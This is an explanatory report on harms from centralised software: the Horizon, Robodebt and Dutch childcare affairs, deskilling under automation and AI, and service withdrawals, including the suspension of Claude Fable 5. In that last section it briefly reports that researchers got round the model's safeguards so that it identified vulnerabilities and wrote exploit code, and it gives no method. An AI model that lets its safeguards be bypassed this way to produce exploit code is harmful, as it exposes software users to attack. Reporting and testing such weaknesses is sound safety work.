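Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports that courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year in the seven years before the Horizon accounting system was introduced. The Law Gazette reports more than 900 convictions of subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, which is over 50 a year. Chance cannot explain such a rise. Horizon might have been revealing thefts that the old paper accounts had missed, or showing shortfalls that did not exist. The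 Post Office could have found out which by checking the transaction records behind a sample of shortfalls.

The Post Office had little reason to look for faults in its Horizon accounting system, because it was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor. Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales, reported unexplained shortfalls in 2000, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office continued to defend Horizon. Bates and 554 others eventually sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls.

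Fujitsu could have told the courts about the faults, and ministers could have ordered an independent investigation. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that senior and junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors (Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*). He also found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that more than 13 may have killed themselves because of the affair (BBC, *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*).

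### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. The benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a total for a longer period, sometimes the whole year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights.

If a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half, her tax record shows earnings of A$26,000. Averaging this over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. If the benefit stops at an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

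Income averaging works for people with a steady wage all year, but few people on unemployment benefit have one. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that three-quarters of the people affected by robodebt had received one of two benefits, for unemployed people or for young people. Only 20 to 40 per cent of people on those benefits earned anything while receiving them. For the rest, any wages in the tax records came from times when they were not on the benefit.

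Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt left that work to recipients, some of whom had to account for wages from several years earlier. If they did not answer, the software could use the average. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as officials had previously sent in a year.

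The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that averaging as the scheme used it "neither produced accurate results" nor complied with the law. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law. Ministers and senior officials in two departments had the power to stop the scheme, as did the cabinet, but the proposal the cabinet received did not explain the legal problem.

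Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. Those first-level decisions were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases, so it could cancel one person's debt and keep sending the same calculation to everyone else.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

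The Dutch tax authority pays many parents a childcare benefit in advance, and parents pay part of the cost themselves. For years, officials reclaimed the whole benefit if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share. A mother who received €10,000 but could prove paying only €1,500 of her €2,000 share might have to repay all €10,000.

From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for review. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The model did not calculate the debts, and officials also cut off whole groups of parents because they suspected a particular childminding agency.

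The staff who reviewed a high-scoring application did not know why the model had flagged it. Parents often could not learn what proof was missing, and officials had blacked out many pages of the files that some parents obtained in 2019. Officials also refused an ordinary repayment plan to any parent they decided had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

The tax authority, ministers, parliament or the courts could have stopped this. In March 2017 one of the authority's lawyers advised it to compensate a group of parents, and in August the National Ombudsman criticised their treatment. But the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, kept upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

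A Dutch parliamentary inquiry, the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, blamed all three branches of the state in its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). According to the broadcaster EO, the inquiry held the lower house of parliament jointly responsible because it had passed bad laws. On receiving the report, the speaker said in a speech published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2024) that trying to fight the system had been practically hopeless from the start.

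### How many people, and for how long

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | About 1,000 wrongly prosecuted, and thousands more who paid false shortfalls | Over 400,000 with unlawful debts | Over 40,000 parents recognised as victims by 2025 |
| Early warning | Bates's complaints, 2000 | Government lawyers' advice, 2014 | Internal legal advice, March 2017 |
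| Turning point | High Court judgment, December 2019 | Government's concession in court, November 2019 | Council of State ruling, October 2019 |
| Redress | About £1,666 million by July 2026 | A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020; A$475 million more agreed in 2025 | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |

The number of prosecutions comes from The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The UK Government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) shows payments to more than 13,300 claimants, so people with convictions are a small minority of those harmed. The government had also spent £126.1 million on legal costs to run the redress schemes by the end of June 2026, according to the UK Government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026).

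Counts of Robodebt's victims differ because sources measure different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The A$1.2 billion settlement was mostly refunds and cancelled debts, with only A$112 million in compensation.

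None of the three affairs ended when the errors stopped. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits affair in January 2021, and in 2025 a later government still hoped to finish compensating parents by 2027. In Britain, a committee of MPs published another report on justice for subpostmasters in March 2026, and the government replied in June. By July 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had announced only the first volume of its final report.

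### What the software caused

One way to separate the software's role from people's is to ask how much harm would remain without the software's error.

Without Horizon's faults, there would have been far fewer false shortfalls. But if the Post Office had treated an unexplained shortfall as something to investigate, the same faults would mostly have led to irritating phone calls and corrected accounts. Instead, it used the false evidence the software created to impose debts and bring prosecutions. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, accepted in its *We apologise unreservedly* that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm.

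Robodebt's software seems to have worked as officials intended. A clerk doing the same calculation by hand would have got the same wrong answer. Automation made it easy to repeat that error hundreds of thousands of times, and removed the employee who might have noticed that a claimant had no job in the months concerned.

In the Netherlands, the law, the courts' reading of it and officials' suspicion of parents caused most of the financial damage. Under the all-or-nothing rule, parents would have lost the whole benefit even if officials had picked files at random. The risk model changed which parents were harmed, and its use of nationality made that selection discriminatory.

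Only the Dutch model learned from data, and none of the three systems needed advanced AI. More accurate software might have prevented some of Horizon's or Robodebt's errors, but it would not have made the Dutch repayment rule fairer. In all three cases, people kept defending the results after they had good evidence against them.

### Is one system easier to audit?

Defenders of central systems can reply that thousands of separate officials also make mistakes, and nobody can test them all. They can add that a single program produces one set of records, and that fixing the program corrects every later decision. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination is easier to detect when all employers share one hiring algorithm.

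After the error at Dalmellington, Fujitsu searched its records and found more than a hundred similar duplicates going back to 2010. Comparing Robodebt's averages with a few hundred people's payslips would have exposed the scheme's flaw before any letters were sent. Computer Weekly's *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an ‘outcome’* describes how one group action by 555 subpostmasters discredited Horizon. If individual bookkeepers had made the errors, hundreds of separate actions against them could not have settled as much at once.

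With the Post Office's earlier software, Capture, each branch ran its own copy on its own computer. In a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, who campaigned for subpostmasters, recalled that the Post Office at first had no information about Capture. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. He thought there were fewer than 30 criminal cases. Many branches still relied on the same flawed program, but its scattered records made it harder to investigate than Horizon.

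The body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice has sent two of the Capture convictions to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing appeals. Flinders, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, quotes Railton's explanation that other evidence may support these convictions and that it is unclear how far they relied on Capture. The government's advisory board on Horizon compensation replied in June 2026 that this argument was neither balanced nor persuasive.

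An organisation that can audit its system may not want to. If a clerk makes a mistake, the office can apologise and pay for that one mistake. If the Post Office had admitted that Horizon had produced even one false shortfall, it would have cast doubt on every conviction that relied on Horizon. Robodebt created a similar incentive. The department did not appeal against the tribunal decisions it lost, and so avoided the risk that a higher court would publicly rule against the whole scheme. One finding about a central system applies to everyone, which makes the system easy to correct but also gives its owner more to lose from the finding.

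In each case the decisive step came in a court, outside the organisation that ran the system. The three steps happened to fall within eight weeks of one another at the end of 2019, but it is probably no coincidence that all of them came in court. A court could make the Post Office hand over Fujitsu's records of known faults, which no subpostmaster could do alone. But going to court was expensive. The Post Office settled the group action for £57.75 million, and after lawyers and funders took their share, about £12 million was left for the 555 claimants, or roughly £20,000 each.

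An owner with little to defend may act faster. The hospital laboratory in Sheffield that miscalculated women's risks in 2000 had not spent years accusing the women of lying, and it found its fault within months. Three scandals also cannot show how often central systems go wrong. A faulty benefits program that staff repair in a week does not lead to a public inquiry, and scattered human mistakes may never come to light.

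The Dutch affair also shows that decisions made by many people can be nearly as uniform as those made by one system. Individual officials and judges handled the parents' cases, but they applied the same harsh rule, so parents had little chance of a different answer.

### Whether the law has changed

The Council of State abandoned the Dutch all-or-nothing rule in 2019, and parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to Australia's privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when software uses personal information to make significant decisions. Disclosure would not have stopped Robodebt, since most people who received its debt notices knew that a computer was involved.

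Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales could use a computer's output as evidence only if they showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on changing this rule in 1995. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office's lawyers supported a change and called the rule "somewhat onerous". Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000.

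Since then courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. Subpostmasters had difficulty showing that the software may have been faulty because Fujitsu and the Post Office had the fault records.

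Section 69, which required evidence that a computer was working properly, might not have saved many of the subpostmasters even if it had stayed in force. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the country's highest court accepted a store detective's word that the computer behind a shop's tills had been working. Fujitsu's staff gave evidence in support of Horizon in several trials, and could presumably have signed whatever statement the rule required. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose evidence. A duty to hand over the list of known faults would probably have helped defendants more than a general assurance that the system was working. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by an Act of May 2024.

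Successive governments have resisted changing the presumption because computers now produce evidence for almost every trial. CILEX's *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), the response of a lawyers' professional body, also gives convenience as a main reason for the presumption. In January 2025 the government asked for views on a narrower reform, which would cover results that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud alert, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings.

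In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, but withdrew her amendment after the debate (Parallel Parliament). At the next stage, in March, Lord Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister would use the rules of criminal procedure instead (Parallel Parliament). He complained that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a software fault could make her case without access to the system. The bill became law in April, and the Ministry of Justice's *Victims come first in new justice law* does not list a change to computer evidence among the main measures.

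## Losing the ability to work without the system

An organisation that discovers a serious fault in its software may have to keep using it for lack of an alternative. The Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon five years after the High Court found that the system could create false shortfalls.

An organisation can lose its manual fallback without anyone deciding to get rid of it. Suppose a bank employs 100 people to assess loan applications by hand, then buys software that lets it do the same work with 20 of them. Each year a tenth of the remaining original staff leave, and the bank replaces them with people who have only ever used the software. After seven years, only about ten of the 20 (0.9⁷ = 48 per cent) have assessed a loan without it. If the software fails, the bank can handle at most a tenth of its usual applications, and probably fewer, because those ten are out of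 practice. An outage of ten working days leaves a backlog of at least nine days' work. If the bank can then work 10 per cent faster than usual, it needs at least another 90 working days to catch up.

The paper procedures also go out of date. The printed forms have fields for information that the bank no longer collects, and the emergency manual lists the phone numbers of people who have retired. Spare desks and a second supplier seem wasteful in years without a failure. A manager who cuts them saves money at once and may have left before anyone needs them. These losses happen faster when the system is reliable, because staff rarely get to practise working without it.

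None of this is peculiar to AI, as SÅRK's interviews with Swedish computer users showed in the 1970s.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over the routine control of temperatures, flows and pressures. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

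Taking over requires skills that operators no longer practise. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Operators mostly take over when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm may not have that time.

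Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The automatic controls can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators would not have. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. At one plant, the night shift kept in practice by switching the process to manual whenever the managers were away. Bainbridge added that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

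In her paper she argued from earlier studies and did not measure how fast skills fade. Her argument also applies better to some jobs than others. A loan officer can take an hour over a difficult case, so she doesn't need a chemical operator's timing. She still needs a sense of which borrowers repay, and she can hardly develop one if the software makes every decision.

### Trials that took the AI away

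Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether AI help causes people to do worse without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, two of them on fractions, with 1,222 people in all. Some participants had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if asked. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

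In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these last problems, while those who had always worked alone solved 74 per cent. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, while weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the other group 77 per cent. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but this could easily have been chance.

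Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget fractions. A more likely explanation for the result is that the people without AI had just practised on eleven problems, while many of the others had not. Some may also have stopped trying, because their pay did not depend on their answers. The result supports the idea that AI help displaces practice, but it is much weaker evidence that AI help destroys a skill someone already has.

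*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less in the first place when they use AI. In the study, 52 programmers did two tasks that required Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used before. Half could ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for explanations or for the complete code. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, a gap reported in the paper as 17 per cent. The AI group also did not finish the tasks significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions for the AI.

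The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Among those with AI, the four who left all the coding to the AI finished fastest and scored 39 per cent. The seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65 per cent and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and again people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

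This trial is relevant to new staff who never learn the work. But as Anthropic, where Tamkin works, points out in its summary, the quiz covered ideas participants had used only minutes earlier, so it cannot show what a programmer would know after a year of working with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general gap in the evidence, because experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but do not show what they have learned. Keeping people away from AI for long enough to compare them may also be difficult. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

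### Doctors who had become used to AI

Evidence about established skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. They could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

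The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the detection levels in the two studies are not directly comparable.

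| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish comparison has several weaknesses. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free time to see other patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall in detection, and doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues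 still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for doctors' tiredness.

The middle column of the table is also evidence against a simple loss of skill, because detection was lower than before even when the Polish doctors had the AI's help. A change in patients or workload could lower detection both with and without the AI, although doctors who had stopped looking carefully might also miss things that the AI missed. The doctors' examinations found the same average number of advanced adenomas, which are the ones that matter most for cancer.

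The Norwegian result is not conclusive either. Pedersen and colleagues did not randomise the order of the phases. The study ran from November 2021 to June 2025, and the less experienced doctors were still learning during that time, so their progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of these doctors did fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error for the experienced doctors also allows for a fall of roughly five points.

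Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, and they cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian papers, so they do not come from rival groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Doctors probably do change their habits when AI is available, but nobody has yet shown that they have lost the skill.

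### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers can test them safely in simulators. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had sixteen airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 747 with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

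*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how accurately pilots flew a manual approach. The two studies disagree somewhat about how well pilots retain hand-flying skills. Neither assigned pilots to years of automated or manual flying, so other differences between pilots could have contributed to the results.

The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how dangerous a missing skill can be. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover from it, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, a task left to autopilots. They lacked the skill because nobody had taught it to them, not because they had lost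 it, which is close to what Bainbridge feared for later generations of operators.

Automation has almost certainly prevented many more accidents than lost flying skills have caused, so the loss of those skills does not mean that airlines should have kept more flying manual.

### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals usually have "downtime procedures" for working without computers. Nurses write charts by hand, staff carry test results between departments, and doctors rely on what patients can tell them about their medicines. These procedures work best during planned maintenance that lasts a few hours, which staff have been through before.

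Criminal attacks have forced hospitals to use them for much longer. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* describes a ten-day shutdown at Hollywood Presbyterian Hospital in 2016 and an attack in 2021 that disabled clinical and non-clinical systems across Ireland's health service. The Irish service took about four months to restore nearly all of them. Ascension, an American chain of about 140 hospitals, went without its electronic records for around five weeks in 2024. No study has established how long hospitals can safely work this way.

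Some work can't be done on paper, such as radiotherapy, where the machine needs a computer to deliver the planned dose. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes a centre where fewer than ten patients waited an extra two weeks to begin treatment because staff had to rebuild the planning system. At another hospital network, the response to an attack cut off records, scans, phones and email at the same time, so staff also lost the tools they would normally use to organise a fallback.

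Hospitals that fall back on paper also treat fewer people. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day during the week of the attack in May 2017, although activity across all hospitals did not change significantly. In the United States, *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found disruption at emergency departments near an attacked hospital. An attacked hospital therefore relies partly on its neighbours, which can help much less if they have lost the same system.

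**Effects on patients.** Harm to patients is harder to measure. Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in deaths, but called deaths a crude measure of harm. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. The attack is unlikely to have caused this difference. If 100 is the normal value for a year and the disruption lasted a week, deaths that week would have had to be almost five times the usual number to raise the index by 7 points. It is more likely that the hospitals with outdated computers also had other problems that raised the index.

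American insurance records provide better evidence. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) examined patients who were already in hospital when a ransomware attack began, so the attack could not have influenced their choice of hospital. Their risk of dying there rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. This is a serious harm, though the number of deaths is small for a country the size of the United States over six years.

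*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collects 316 kinds or instances of harm from 59 published studies and from posts on Reddit. It identifies two groups at particular risk. One consists of people with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, for whom a delay of minutes matters. The other includes people with cancer or diabetes, whose treatment depends on digital systems and who can deteriorate quickly without it. The collection is useful for planning, but more than half of it comes from Reddit, and it cannot show how often harm occurs.

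None of these findings separates the effect of lost skill from the effect of lost information. During an outage, a nurse who remembers how to keep a paper chart still cannot look up yesterday's allergy warning. To measure the effect of lost skill, researchers would have to compare hospitals whose staff had once worked on paper with hospitals whose staff never had.

### Which losses matter

Plenty of skills disappear without harm. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone suffers for it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares its title with the Polish study it discusses, compare AI with calculators and autopilots. They argue that doctors who hand part of a task to AI may simply be using their attention better. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent, working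 badly or misleading. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

Calculators and autopilots differ, however, in how easily users can replace them when they fail. Someone whose calculator breaks can borrow another, because calculators do not all fail together, but a pilot whose autopilot fails in mid-flight has to fly without it. The colonoscopy systems are more like calculators, since they run on equipment in the clinic, and a clinic can usually postpone a routine examination for a few days if the equipment breaks. A drop in unaided detection would then do little harm, unless many clinics lost the AI for months or doctors had to work without it on some days anyway, as they did in Poland. An AI service that thousands of organisations reach over the internet is less like a calculator, because its users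 may all need their old skills on the same day.

The harm from an outage depends as much on how long the work can wait as on how long the tool is unavailable. An emergency department can put off very little. A bank can put off most loans for two days, but not for weeks, which is how long the cyberattack on Change Healthcare held up American medical claims.

People may also need the skill while the tool is running, to notice when it is wrong. Shen and Tamkin's finding about errors in code and the pilots' difficulty in recognising a failed instrument are more relevant to this than to outages. For outages, the hospital studies provide the most direct evidence of harm, and the pilot studies best show which abilities fade. In the trials with AI so far, people have lost access to it after using it for minutes or months. Losing the software would be a much harder test for an office that has let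 it decide cases for ten years and has hired most of its staff in that time.

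## When the provider or a government withdraws the service

When criminals disabled hospitals' computers, the hospitals and their suppliers all wanted the systems back. But a supplier or a government can also stop a service that is working properly. Repairs can't restore it then, so the customer has to negotiate, go to court or use something else.

### How a working service can end

A supplier may stop a service because it loses money, seems unsafe or competes with something else the supplier sells. It may also restrict the service, for example by blocking requests it used to answer. In a contract dispute, the customer usually gets some warning because most contracts set a notice period.

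AI developers also retire old versions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because many people complained. Business customers normally get longer notice, but they also have to test the replacement. A bank that has tested one version on thousands of payslips needs to test the next one too, since it may make different mistakes. If the bank skips the tests, its staff may not notice those mistakes, because the service will still produce results.

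A court or ministry can order a supplier to stop providing a service, sometimes immediately. Sanctions forbid companies from dealing with a named person, organisation or country. The rules can be unclear and the penalties for breaking them can be heavy, so a cautious supplier may cut off more than the law requires.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how governments can use such orders to pressure others. Newcomers to a network gain most by joining whatever is already best connected, so a few central points tend to end up carrying most of the traffic. A government with legal power over a central point can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect". It can also shut an opponent out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". To do either, it needs suitable laws and agencies at home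 as well as power over the company.

One of their two main examples is SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, after American pressure, the European Union made SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, disconnect many Iranian banks. SWIFT's duplicate centres, which SÅRK noted in 1979, protected banks against fires and power cuts, but they don't help a bank that SWIFT is forbidden to serve.

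American companies run most of the leading clouds and AI models, so the US government has legal power over many of the central systems. But customers can leave an AI model more easily than SWIFT. A firm can change its model, perhaps to an open-weight one, without persuading anybody else, whereas a bank that builds its own payment network gains nothing until other banks join.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

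Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for foreign nationals in or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

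The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic obeyed, but in a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including some from competitors, had found the same vulnerabilities. The government's side is harder to assess because the government had not published the order when lawyers examined the case in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

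Most users had a substitute at once. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report, explains that new conversations went to the user's usual model or to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Conversations already open in Fable 5 ended with an error. Other companies' software that requested Fable 5 by name stopped getting answers until programmers switched it to another model.

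The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but during ordinary programming it also stops more harmless requests than before and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's account includes no estimate of what the suspension cost its customers.

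The suspension was a mild test of dependence, because Fable 5 was three days old and few customers could have built much around it. An order against every Claude model would have hurt far more people. The suspension was a better test of how fast a government can act. Swedish computer users in the 1970s expected to last at least two or three months if imports stopped, because they would still have had their machines, whereas Fable 5 users had nothing on their own premises to keep running.

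Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, acknowledged that the suspension had affected customers in Britain and linked it to technological sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The United States had shown that it could create a chokepoint, but there is little sign that it was trying to put pressure on Britain or any other country. The pressure was on Anthropic, and foreign customers lost access as a side effect. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, who hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would go back on general release.

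### The prosecutor's email

Sanctions led to an earlier withdrawal of service. In February 2025 the United States imposed them on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

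Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both accounts agree that Khan lost his Microsoft account and the court kept its own, but they don't establish whether Microsoft decided to disconnect him or the court did so to protect everyone else's service.

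Khan could open a new email account in minutes. Replacing old messages, shared files and calendars is harder, and neither report of the incident specifies how much of that he lost. The court took the risk seriously enough to look for another supplier. In October 2025, eight months after the sanctions, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source package.

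### Two decisions by OpenAI

Cursor's programming tool lets users choose among several companies' AI models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. Twitter and xAI, both now part of SpaceX, had broken OpenAI's terms, and Musk had admitted xAI's breach under oath. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but refused to supply Cursor with any new models, including its forthcoming Astra.

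OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw, because its own tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon.

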